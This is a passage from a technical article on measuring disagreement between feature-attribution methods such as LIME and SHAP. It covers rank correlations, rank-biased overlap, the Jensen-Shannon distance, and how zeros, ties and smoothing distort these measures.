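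However, a feature with a share of zero in either list has a weight of zero, however important it is in the other. If one method divides all the importance between quizzes and delay, and another divides it between sessions and regularity, every weight is zero and both distances are 0, the same as for identical lists. Without some adjustment, the approach is therefore unsuitable for sparse explanations such as LIME's. The distances also have no fixed maximum, which makes values from different models harder to compare. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend the Spearman version for large data because it is faster, but speed hardly matters here. Even 420 features form only 87,990 pairs, and Vigna describes an algorithm for weighted τ that doesn't need to check every pair.

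### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, comes from research on search engines. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that may be incomplete or have only some members in common, such as the results of two search engines for the same query. It compares the first place of the two lists, then the first two places, then the first three, and so on. At each depth *d*, the agreement *A* is the number of shared items divided by *d*. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements:

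RBO = (1 − *p*) × (*A*₁ + *p* *A*₂ + *p*² *A*₃ + …)

The persistence *p*, between 0 and 1, can be interpreted as the probability that someone reading down the list continues from one place to the next, so readers look at 1/(1 − *p*) places on average. A *p* of 0.8 to 0.9 would match the data scientists who looked at the top five to ten features. RBO is 0 when the lists share no features and 1 when they are identical.

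In the redrawn pair of charts from the first section, one order is quizzes, delay, sessions, regularity and the other is delay, quizzes, regularity, sessions. Their top features differ, so the agreement at depth 1 is 0. At depth 2 both lists contain quizzes and delay, so the agreement is 1. At depth 3 they share two of three features (0.67), and from depth 4 onwards they contain the same four features, so the agreement stays at 1. With *p* = 0.5, the weights for the first three depths are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which leaves 0.125 for the rest, and RBO is 0.46. With *p* = 0.9, it is 0.87. Because RBO can change this much with *p*, a value reported without its *p* means very little.

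The high value at *p* = 0.9 also shows why RBO is a poor choice for models with few features. Depths from 4 onwards have 73% of the weight, and the agreement there is always 1. Even if the second list were the reverse of the first, RBO would be 0.78. Vigna notes that RBO, unlike a correlation, isn't designed to reach its minimum when a list is reversed. For short lists, *p* has to be small enough that most of the weight falls before the end of the list.

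RBO does much better on long lists, as the following calculations show. The values for the random order are averages, and RBO uses *p* = 0.9.

| Measure | 5 features, top two swapped | 5 features, bottom two swapped | 420 features, same top ten, rest random | 420 features, top ten reversed, rest the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.99997 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
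| ρ on Savage scores | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| τ with 1/rank weights | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| RBO | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

Of these measures, only RBO gives the lists with the same top ten a higher value than the lists with the top ten reversed. The weighted coefficients are still 0.97 or 0.98 for the reversed lists, mostly because both lists put the same ten features ahead of the other 410. That is agreement too, so someone who only wants to know which features matter might prefer those values.

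RBO can also compare a LIME explanation limited to ten features with a SHAP explanation of all 420, without requiring an order for the 410 that LIME left out. Software then usually reports an estimate for the missing part of the list. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows how to calculate this estimate and its upper and lower bounds when some items are tied. However, RBO gives almost no weight to features far down the list, and its scale has no negative values to distinguish opposite orders from unrelated ones.

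### How much the methods agreed in practice

Krishna and colleagues applied their six measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each input. They increased the number of samples for each method until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain large differences. They had defined rank correlation for features that a user selects, but they calculated it over all the features.

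They explained a neural network's predictions on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. Fourteen of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants. With so few features, this disagreement can't come mainly from a long tail of irrelevant ones. Some pairs agreed consistently, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input.

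Agreement was lower for a model that classified news articles, where each word is a feature. The rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.27 for LIME and 0.11 for KernelSHAP. Rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Both the top-*k* measures and the full correlation were low, so the disagreement isn't confined to unimportant words.

The results for images are harder to interpret. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail explains the difference. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, many of them irrelevant background, so ρ could be near zero even if the methods agreed on the important parts. But the methods changed along with the level of detail,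 so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. Across four tabular datasets with between 7 and 128 features, the researchers saw no drastic change in agreement as the number of features grew, though LIME and KernelSHAP agreed substantially less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

These figures describe particular models from the early 2020s, including a small image classifier, and may not be typical of current ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the same six measures on three other tabular datasets in 2023 and also found disagreement between methods. On California housing data, LIME and SmoothGrad had a pairwise rank agreement of 56%, which corresponds to a τ of only 0.12. Training the model with an added penalty for disagreement between two gradient methods raised the agreement to 79%, or a τ of 0.58. So how much two methods disagree depends partly on the model.

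Krishna and colleagues also ran an online survey to see how people respond to conflicting explanations. It had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and 12 of them had also taken part in the interviews. Each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of the responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The pairs were not a random sample, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often people meet disagreement at work. The main text of the journal version says the researchers selected pairs with high disagreement, while an appendix says they selected the cases with the highest rank correlation. If the appendix is right, people saw a lot of disagreement even where the orders were most alike, but the appendix may simply contain a slip.

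When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input 7% of the time. Many of their reasons had little to do with the explanations they were shown. About a third cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and about a quarter said that LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tabular data. Another third chose the explanation that better matched their intuition.

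The paper's most quoted figure, that 86% of participants resolved disagreements with ad hoc heuristics or didn't know how to resolve them, covers only the 14 who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed using another metric, such as how faithfully an explanation reflects the model.

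## Comparing how importance is shared out with the Jensen-Shannon distance

In the example with 420 features, two methods agreed completely on the ten most important ones, yet Spearman's ρ was close to zero because the other 410 were in random order. Suppose both methods give each of the top ten the same share of importance, and these shares add up to 95%. The Jensen-Shannon distance is then at most about 0.22, however differently the methods divide the remaining 5%, because the distance depends on how much importance the methods assign differently.

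### From shares to a distance

The calculation starts from the importance shares, which are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose one method gives quizzes a share of 0.5, delay 0.3 and sessions 0.2, while a second gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Lists like these have the same form as probability distributions, so measures for comparing distributions apply to them. The basic one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced for telling statistical populations apart. It has collected many names since, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "directed divergence" and "information for discrimination" among them. For two lists of shares *p* and *q*, it is

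*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p*₁ × log₂(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ × log₂(*p*₂/*q*₂) + … + *p*ₙ × log₂(*p*ₙ/*q*ₙ)

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of a feature's two shares, multiplied by the first share. A feature with the same share in both lists adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

This divergence is awkward for comparing explanation methods because its value depends on which chart is *p*. For the first pair of charts at the start (30%, 27%, 23% and 20% against 85%, 10%, 4% and 1%), it is 1.38 if the first chart is *p* and 0.99 if the second is, and there is no reason to prefer either. It is also infinite whenever a feature has a share of zero in *q* but not in *p*, which is very common with LIME. Adding the values for the two directions makes the measure symmetric, but the sum can still be infinite.

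Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced measures that allow such zeros. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each list with the midpoint *m* of the two, which is the average of the shares feature by feature, and then averages the results:

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ × *D*(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ × *D*(*q* ‖ *m*)

The midpoint is above zero wherever either list is, so the divergence is always finite. In the example, the midpoint is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), and

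*D*(*p* ‖ *m*) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) = 0.257 + 0 − 0.161 = 0.096

The second list is the first in reverse, so *D*(*q* ‖ *m*) is also 0.096 bits (the logarithms are to base 2). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two, so it is 0.096 bits as well. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, or 0.31.

Because the divergence is a sum over features, an analyst can see how much each feature contributes to a disagreement. In this example, quizzes and sessions contribute half each. For the pair of charts, quizzes contribute 0.099 bits, delay 0.029, sessions 0.053 and regularity 0.076, for a total of 0.257. Sessions and regularity both lose 19 percentage points from one chart to the other, but regularity contributes more because its share falls almost to zero, from 20% to 1%. The breakdown works for the divergence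 but not for the distance, because the square roots of the parts don't add up to the square root of the total.

### What it means to treat shares as probabilities

The Jensen-Shannon distance only requires numbers that are at least zero and add up to 1, so the shares don't have to represent chances. A share of 0.5 for quizzes means that quizzes account for half of the total importance, not that they had a 50% chance of causing the prediction. The distance is meaningful only if importance can be divided among features, like a budget.

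SHAP scores divide up the gap between the prediction and the average, so treating them as shares is fairly natural, at least when they all have the same sign. Shares fit DiCE less well. In the earlier example of the married salesman, education changed in 40% of the altered records, but its share is only 22% because the scores add up to 1.8, and that 22% is not a fraction of anything DiCE counted. The total of LIME's absolute coefficients has no obvious meaning either. Comparing shares is still reasonable for these methods, but shares show only relative importance and lose the original meaning of the scores.

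The Jensen-Shannon divergence can be interpreted through a guessing game. One player tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two lists, draws a feature from it at random in proportion to its share, and shows the feature to a second player, who guesses which list it came from. The result of the coin toss is one bit of information, and the divergence is how much of that bit the second player learns from the feature on average. In the worked example this is only 0.096 bits. The player's best strategy is to guess the first list after seeing quizzes and the second after seeing sessions. Seeing delay doesn't help. This strategy is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the lists were identical and 100% if they didn't overlap.

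Lin also proved bounds that relate the divergence to the probability of a wrong guess and to the variational distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Half of that sum is the amount of importance that would have to move to turn one list into the other, which is 0.3 in the example. When two methods disagree about 30% of the importance, the Jensen-Shannon distance is between 0.26 and 0.55. It is 0.55 if each method gives the disputed importance to features that the other scores at zero, as in (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3). An analyst telling a teacher how much the methods disagree might do better to quote the 30%, which can be explained without logarithms.

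### Logarithms, square roots and software defaults

The base of the logarithm changes both the result and its maximum. With natural logarithms, the worked example has a divergence of 0.066 and a distance of 0.26, while two lists with no overlap have the maximum divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, and the maximum distance of 0.83.

| Logarithm | Divergence | Largest possible divergence | Distance | Largest possible distance |
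|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 2 | 0.096 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Natural | 0.066 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Base 10 | 0.029 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

A reported Jensen-Shannon value of 0.26 could therefore be the distance for this example with natural logarithms, or the base-2 divergence for the pair of charts, whose distance is 0.51. A report needs to specify the base and whether the value is the divergence or its square root. Readers can then convert a distance to the base-2 distance by dividing it by the largest possible distance for its base.

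Software defaults make the confusion more likely. In SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the function `jensenshannon` returns the square root of the divergence and uses the natural logarithm unless the user names another base. The examples in its documentation use both base 2 and the natural logarithm. The first uses base 2 to compare two lists with no overlap and returns 1.0. The next compares (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5) without naming a base and returns 0.46, which would be 0.56 in base 2.

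In R, the *jsd* function from the package dlookr returns the divergence, using natural logarithms by default, with base 2 and base 10 as options. According to its documentation, it returns individual values unless the user asks for the total. Another R package, philentropy, returned the divergence under the name "distance", as a user pointed out on GitHub after comparing its output with SciPy's. With their default bases, SciPy gives 0.26 for the worked example and *jsd* gives a total of 0.066. Running a function on (1, 0) and (0, 1) helps identify what it computes. A result of 1 indicates base 2, 0.83 a distance with natural logarithms, and 0.69 a divergence with natural logarithms. Because the distance and the divergence are both 1 in base 2, a second test with (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is useful for distinguishing them. In base 2, it gives 0.56 for the distance and 0.31 for the divergence.

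SciPy also divides each list by its sum, so it accepts raw scores, but the user still has to take absolute values first. If a table has one row per student and one column per feature, the user has to set `axis=1` to get one value per student. The default setting works down the columns and compares how each feature's importance is distributed over the students. It returns one value per feature, and the result looks plausible.

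### Why take the square root?

A distance should be zero only for identical lists and have the same value in both directions. It should also satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one list to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. *On Metric Divergences of Probability Measures* uses these conditions to define a metric divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence meets the first two conditions but not the triangle inequality.

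Suppose one method gives all importance to quizzes, another gives all of it to delay, and a third gives half to each. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the first two is 1. The third has a divergence of 0.31 from each of them, and these add up to 0.62, which is less than 1. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so the first two are still 1 apart, but the third is 0.56 from each of them, for a total of 1.12.

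Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, proved that the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence always satisfies the triangle inequality. Their metric is the Jensen-Shannon distance multiplied by √2, a constant factor that doesn't affect the inequality. Taking a power of a divergence can also produce a metric in other cases, and *A New Class of Metric Divergences* restates a condition under which it does. It doesn't work for every divergence; for example, no power of the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions satisfies the triangle inequality. ELKI, a data-mining toolkit, has separate classes for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root, and cites Endres and Schindelin for the proof.

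The triangle inequality is useful for comparing more than two methods. If LIME and CEM are each within 0.1 of KernelSHAP, they are at most 0.2 from each other, so methods close to a common centre are also fairly close to one another. This makes it sensible to cluster methods by distance. If KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP are 0.05 apart, while LIME is 0.40 from one and 0.42 from the other, a clustering algorithm would first join the two SHAP versions and add LIME much later. Many clustering algorithms would also run on the divergences, but without the triangle inequality, a method could be close to two others that are far apart.

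The same property speeds up searches. An analyst might look for students whose attributions are within 0.2 of a particular student's. If that student's attribution is 0.1 from a reference attribution and another student's is 0.7 from it, the two students' attributions are at least 0.6 apart, so the software can skip the second student without computing the exact distance. This could save a lot of time when searching millions of records, though it hardly matters for a few hundred students.

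Taking the square root of the divergence makes small disagreements look larger. A divergence of 0.01 bits becomes a distance of 0.1, and a divergence of 0.04 bits becomes 0.2. Readers used to correlations may think a distance of 0.2 means more disagreement than it does.

### What the distance cannot see

The shares leave out the signs and overall size of the scores, and the distance also doesn't account for similarity between features. It matches features by name and treats any two different features as equally different. Moving all the importance from quizzes in week 9 to quizzes in week 10 therefore gave a distance of 1 earlier. Moving it to forum posts in week 1 would also give 1, although a teacher would see the first case as near agreement and the second as complete disagreement.

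Correlated features cause the same problem. Suppose the course model uses both the number of quizzes a student opened and the number she submitted, and the two are almost always equal. One method gives 60% of the importance to quizzes opened and nothing to quizzes submitted. A second gives 30% to each. Both divide the remaining 40% identically. The distance is 0.43, even though both methods give the two quiz features 60% in total. If the second method had given the whole 60% to quizzes submitted, the distance would be 0.77, the same as if it had given that 60% to the student's age.

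A simple remedy is to add up the shares of similar features and compute the divergence again. The new value measures the disagreement between groups of features, and subtracting it from the original divergence gives the disagreement within groups. If the divergence is 0.40 bits for weekly scores and 0.10 bits after adding up each behaviour's weeks, three quarters of the disagreement is about when a behaviour mattered and one quarter is about which behaviour mattered. As with the contributions of single features, this subtraction works for divergences but not for distances. The analyst must choose the groups using knowledge of the features, not the attributions. Otherwise, merging the features that cause a disagreement could make almost any disagreement disappear.

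### Euclidean and earth mover's distance

The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the shares. It is 0.42 for the worked example, on a scale that ends at 1.41. It also takes no account of similarity between features, and with long lists it can be small even when two methods have no features in common. Suppose one method spreads its importance evenly over 210 of the 420 weekly scores and another spreads it evenly over the other 210. Each difference is tiny, and squaring makes it smaller still, so the Euclidean distance is only 0.10, while the Jensen-Shannon distance is 1.

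The two measures also treat small shares differently. Euclidean distance gives a rise from 1% to 2% the same weight as a rise from 50% to 51%, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the first about 34 times as much weight as the second. This is because, as Endres and Schindelin note, the square root of the χ² (chi-squared) distance approximates their metric. The χ² distance divides each squared difference by the size of the shares, so the same change counts more when the shares are small. That seems right if it matters that a feature has gone from irrelevant to slightly relevant, but it is a disadvantage if small shares are mostly estimation error.

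The earth mover's distance can take similarity into account. If one list is piles of earth and the other is holes, the distance between them is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. If travel is measured in weeks, moving all the importance from week 9 to week 10 takes 1 unit of work, and moving it from week 1 to week 10 takes 9.

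The earth mover's distance is difficult to apply because it requires defining how far apart every two features are. Weeks and pixels have natural distances, but there is no obvious distance between forum posts and regularity. Analysts could use one minus the absolute correlation between the features, although the result would then depend on the dataset as well as the attributions. If every two features are 1 apart, the earth mover's distance is the amount of importance that has to move, which is 0.3 in the worked example. The Jensen-Shannon distance is therefore a reasonable choice for ordinary tables of unrelated features. For time series and images, the earth mover's distance is worth reporting alongside it.

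### Measuring the habits of attribution methods

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) used the distance to test whether attribution methods select certain words or positions in a text more often than others. Two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, were trained on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as commas and full stops. The class labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn, and an unbiased method should have selected every position equally often.

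For each test sequence, they recorded only the token with the highest score. Over 1,000 sequences, this gave each method a distribution over positions and another over tokens. These are real frequencies, so treating them as probabilities needs no special justification. Kamp and colleagues then computed three kinds of distance:

- between versions of the same model trained with different random seeds, to see whether a preference is stable
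- between a method's distribution and a uniform one, to measure its overall bias
- between a method and each of the other five methods, to find outliers

Plain gradients had by far the strongest position bias in most cases. On the sequences of commas and full stops, their distance from uniform was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average, but more bias towards particular tokens. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, though a comparison of two models can't show that reducing one bias increases the other.

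The values for tokens and positions are also not directly comparable. A method that always picks the same one of 20 positions has a distance of 0.92 from uniform, while one that always picks the comma over the full stop has a distance of 0.56. Low values for token bias on these sequences are partly a result of having only two tokens to choose from.

In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in its positions was also the furthest from uniform. Kamp and colleagues suggest that an outlier may be more likely to be unreliable. However, some of this pattern follows from the triangle inequality. On the commas and full stops with ModernBERT, plain gradients were on average 0.51 from the other methods, which were on average 0.24 from uniform, so plain gradients had to be at least 0.27 from uniform. An outlier must be biased when most methods are nearly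 unbiased, but it might be the only good method if most of them shared a bias.

In a second experiment, the models learned to detect causal statements in real text almost perfectly. Each input contained three sentences in every possible order, so without position bias, a method's top token should have been in the first, second and third place equally often. For BERT, the top token tended to be in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT, the distances from uniform were only 0.01 to 0.03 in those texts, but in texts with causal statements they ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP.

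These distances compare methods' overall patterns across a whole dataset, not their explanations of individual instances. If one method picks the first token in half of the texts and the last token in the rest, and another does the reverse, the distance between them is 0 even though they never pick the same token.

### Finding the images on which maps differ most

Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) used the divergence to choose examples in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*. Their decoders predict, from a scan of a person's brain activity, how CLIP, a model that links images and text, would represent the picture the person was looking at. They compared decoders for standard CLIP with decoders for versions trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images. To explain a decoder, they scored every pixel by masking one small patch of the picture at a time and measuring how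 much worse the match between brain scan and picture became.

They turned the scores into shares and selected ten of the test images with a high Jensen-Shannon divergence between the maps of different decoders. In these images, the maps for standard CLIP were spread out and often included the background, while those for the other versions concentrated on objects. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but neither the base nor taking the square root changes the order of the images, so the same ten would rank highest.

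Extreme cases can show what kind of disagreement exists, but not how common it is. Bok and colleagues also show ten randomly chosen images and measure typical agreement in other ways. For the first participant, the Spearman correlation between the maps for standard CLIP and for one of the robust versions averaged 0.25 across images, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

The paper doesn't report the average Jensen-Shannon distance, but its figures also put a limit on it. It measures how evenly each map spreads its importance, using entropy on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, and the averages for these two decoders were 0.991 and 0.988. The Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the entropy of the two maps' midpoint minus the average of their entropies, so two nearly even maps can't be far apart. For maps of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for such models, the average divergence can be at most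 about 0.16 bits and the average distance about 0.4. However, the maps' evenness may depend on how the scores are normalised, for which the paper refers to earlier work. Scores can be negative, because masking a patch can improve the match. If the normalisation adds a constant to every pixel, it makes the maps more even and brings them closer together.

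## Zero scores, ties and smoothing

Analysts sometimes smooth scores by adding a small constant to each one. This removes exact zeros, which some measures can't handle. Attributions often contain hundreds of zeros. The Jensen-Shannon distance can use them without smoothing, but in a ranking they become ties, and the way the software orders tied features can greatly change the correlation.

### Where the zeros come from

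Many zero scores come from LIME's feature limit, which is ten by default. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Explainers*, kept the default to make their work easier to reproduce. Their models of student success used 110 features per week, so a ten-week course has 1,100 weekly scores, and LIME leaves at least 1,090 of them at zero. They found that LIME gave high weights to a few features while SHAP gave low weights to many, and they attributed this difference to the limit.

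A zero from LIME therefore means only that the feature was not among the ten selected. An evaluation library on PyPI, the Python package index, includes a test called non-sensitivity, which checks whether an attribution gives zeros only to features that the model doesn't depend on. With a limit of ten features, LIME fails this test whenever the model depends on more than ten.

Counterfactual methods produce zeros because they look for small changes. If DiCE finds four altered records for a student and each changes three weekly values, at most 12 of the 420 features score above zero. Min-max scaling also sets the lowest score to zero, even if that feature mattered.

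### Why the distance needs no smoothing

Suppose one method assigns shares of (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) to quizzes, delay, sessions and regularity, and LIME, limited to two features, assigns (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the first method's shares from LIME's is infinite because it includes the term 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0). The divergence of LIME's shares from the first method's is 0.57 bits, because LIME's zero shares add nothing to the sum in that direction.

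For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the midpoint is (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05), and

*D*(*p* ‖ *m*) = 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.55) + 0 + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.05) = −0.184 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.116

*D*(*q* ‖ *m*) = 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0 = 0.244

The two lists' divergences from their midpoint average 0.180 bits, and the square root of that average gives a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.42. When a feature has a zero in only one list, its midpoint value is half its share in the other list, so the ratio of share to midpoint is 2 and the base-2 logarithm is 1. After averaging, the feature adds half its share to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, here 0.10 bits for sessions and 0.05 bits for regularity.

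Smoothing adds a small constant to every score, which makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence finite, but the result then depends largely on the constant. In this example, a constant of 0.001 gives 1.88 bits and a constant of 0.000001 gives 4.86 bits. Making the constant ten times smaller adds about one bit. The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.42 with either constant and without smoothing.

This problem can arise in practice because some researchers compare attributions with Kullback-Leibler measures. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) uses a symmetric version to check whether a quick run of its method on part of the data gives the same distribution of scores as a full run. That measure would be infinite if even one feature scored zero in only one of the runs. Researchers who use the Jensen-Shannon distance don't have this reason to smooth. So when Swamy and colleagues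 describe it as based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence "with smoothed values", they may mean the midpoint.

Not all software handles zeros correctly. According to its documentation, the Jensen-Shannon distance function in CMSIS-DSP, a signal-processing library, gives meaningless results if the second list has a zero where the first does not. The function skips this check to save time. LIME can therefore be the first list when the other attribution has no zeros, but not the second. A quick test is to compare (1, 0) with (0, 1) in both orders, since a correct function returns its maximum both times.

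### How smoothing distorts long lists

Adding 0.001 to each score hardly matters with four features, but with 420 it can hide much of a disagreement. If two methods each give 0.1 to ten of the 420 features, and the two sets of ten don't overlap, their Jensen-Shannon distance is 1. Adding 0.001 to every score and dividing by the new total reduces the distance to 0.81.

The constant looks tiny next to 0.1, but there are 420 of them. In general, if the scores add up to *S* and the analyst adds *c* to each of *n* features, the added part makes up this fraction of the new total:

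*nc* / (*S* + *nc*)

In the example this is 0.42/1.42, or 30%. So 30% of each smoothed list is the same even spread over all the features, and the two lists agree on that part by construction. With 20 features, the added part would be only 2% and the distance would be 0.96. A constant of 0.000001 adds 0.04% to the list of 420 features, and the distance stays at 0.9997.

The scale of the scores also matters. Dividing by the largest score before smoothing would turn each 0.1 into 1, so the scores would add up to 10, the added 0.001s would together make up 4% of the total, and the distance would be 0.98. The statement "We added 0.001 to avoid zeros" is therefore not enough to reproduce a result.

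Smoothing raw scores can also create a disagreement. Suppose two methods select the same ten features, but one gives each a score of 0.1 and the other a score of 0.01. Each feature has the same share of the total under both methods, so the distance is 0. If 0.001 is added to every raw score, the added amounts make up 30% of the first method's total and 81% of the second's, and the distance rises to 0.44.

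Anyone who needs smoothing for another measure can avoid most of this by converting the scores to shares first, then adding a small total, such as 0.0001, split equally among the features. The total added then doesn't depend on the number of features.

### Zeros as ties

Smoothing does not remove ties from rank correlation, because adding the same constant to equal scores leaves them equal. The usual solution is to give tied features the average of the places they occupy. In the LIME list (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), sessions and regularity occupy places 3 and 4, so both get rank 3.5. Ties also occur above zero. The eight DiCE scores for the married salesman in the earlier example were two of 0.4, two of 0.3 and four of 0.1, so their ranks are 1.5 for each 0.4, 3.5 for each 0.3 and 6.5 for each 0.1.

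Spearman's ρ is then the Pearson correlation of these ranks. Revision *r6816* of SciPy's test code includes a check that the library's Spearman function computes ρ this way. For the lists (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), ρ is 0.95.

The short formula, which uses squared rank differences, gives almost the same value here, but SOWISO's *Association and Correlation*, a teaching page on statistics, restricts it to data without ties. The formula fails badly on long sparse lists. If two methods each give 0.1 to ten of 420 features, with none in common, each method's ten selected features share rank 5.5 and its other 410 share rank 215.5. The correct ρ is −0.02, but the short formula gives 0.93.

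Kendall's coefficient needs a different adjustment. The formula given earlier divides by the number of all pairs. Tigelaar (2009), in *Possible Error in Kendall's Tau (scipy.stats.stats.kendalltau)*, calls it tau-a and notes that it has no handling for ties. Two identical lists that each give 0.1 to the same ten of 420 features would have a tau-a of only 0.05, because 95% of the pairs are ties, which can never count as agreement. The usual alternative, tau-b, is the default in SciPy:

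τ-b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*₁) × (*C* + *D* + *T*₂))

*T*₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first list, and *T*₂ is the number tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both lists don't count, so identical lists have a τ-b of 1. In the four-feature example, five pairs are in the same order in both lists and the sixth is tied only in LIME's list, so τ-b is 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91.

For the sparse lists of 420 features, τ-b and ρ are equal. Both are −0.02 if the methods select no features in common and 0.49 if they share five of the ten. The corresponding Jensen-Shannon distances are 1 and 0.71. A correlation of −0.02 is the lowest possible for two lists of this kind, because neither method orders the features it left out. It is easy to misread as a sign that the rankings are unrelated.

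The order of the ten selected features also has little effect on either coefficient. If both methods select the same ten features but rank them in opposite orders, without ties, ρ is still 0.9996 and τ-b is still 0.98. For long sparse lists, both coefficients depend mostly on how many selected features the methods share.

### When only one list is sparse

A comparison between LIME and a method that scores every feature is harder to interpret. Suppose SHAP gives all 420 features different scores, and LIME selects SHAP's top ten and ranks them in the same order. This is the closest agreement possible when LIME selects only ten features, yet ρ is only 0.26 and τ-b 0.22, because SHAP orders the remaining 410 features and LIME doesn't. With 20 features instead of 420, the highest possible ρ is 0.94, so the limit matters much less for models with few features.

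The limit also sets a minimum for the Jensen-Shannon distance. If SHAP assigns 30% of its total importance to LIME's ten features, the distance is at least 0.70, even if both methods divide importance among those ten in the same proportions. If SHAP assigns them 80%, the minimum is 0.33. For this reason, Swamy and colleagues (2023) avoided comparing exact scores between the two methods.

Neither smoothing nor a tie rule can fix this, because the missing scores are not in the data. Researchers can rerun LIME without a limit to compare what the methods compute about all the features. Or they can set every SHAP score below the top ten to zero to compare the explanations a teacher would see if both charts had ten bars. The second remedy has the same sharp cutoff as the top-*k* measures, but it lets both coefficients reach 1. Researchers who do neither should at least report the highest possible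 ρ next to the one they found.

### Ties broken by column position

The worst errors occur when software gives tied features different ranks. SciPy's `rankdata` function averages tied ranks by default, but its "ordinal" option numbers tied values in the order they appear in the data. The common shortcut of sorting features by score and numbering them from the top usually has a similar effect.

In the earlier example, two lists of 420 features have no selected features in common, and the correct ρ is −0.02. If one method selects columns 1 to 10 and the other selects columns 11 to 20, numbering from the top gives the first method ranks 1 to 420 in column order. The second method's ranks differ only in the first 20 columns, by ten places each. The squared differences add up to 2,000, so ρ comes out as 0.9998.

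ρ depends on which columns the methods select. If one method selects columns 1 to 10 and the other selects columns 411 to 420, ρ is 0.86. If each selects a different ten of the last 20 columns, ρ is 0.73, the lowest possible value. Numbering the ranks from the least important feature upwards, as `rankdata` does, reverses this pattern, so columns 1 to 10 and 11 to 20 give 0.73 and the last 20 columns give 0.9998. In every case, ρ is high because both lists put the 400 features that neither method selected in the same column order.

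Breaking ties at random is no better. If the software shuffles the 410 zeros separately for each method, two identical LIME explanations have an average ρ of 0.07 instead of 1.

Top-*k* measures have the same weakness when *k* is larger than the number of non-zero scores. For example, an analyst might compare the top 20 features of two LIME lists that each have only ten non-zero scores. If those scores are in columns 201 to 210 in one list and 301 to 310 in the other, the software may fill the remaining places in both lists with columns 1 to 10. Feature agreement is then 0.5, although the lists have no important feature in common.

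### Scores that are almost tied

Average ranks apply only to exact ties. Features with scores of 0.0011 and 0.0012 get different ranks, even if a rerun of the method could easily swap them. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports an example from diffusion models, where it compares the predicted influence of one feature on another with the change that actually occurs. The Pearson correlation was 0.76 for features that process text and 0.78 for image features, but the median Spearman correlation was only 0.56 for text and 0.69 for images. The paper attributes the larger gap for text to pairs with similar predicted influence, whose rank order is mostly noise.

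Setting very small scores to zero turns this noise into ties. In the earlier example, where two methods agreed on the top ten features but had the other 410 in random order, ρ was 0.07. If those 410 scores were zero in both lists, ρ would be 1. Because this step can change ρ so much, the threshold needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. A sensible threshold is the typical difference in scores between two runs of the same method on the same student, measured before comparing that method with any other.

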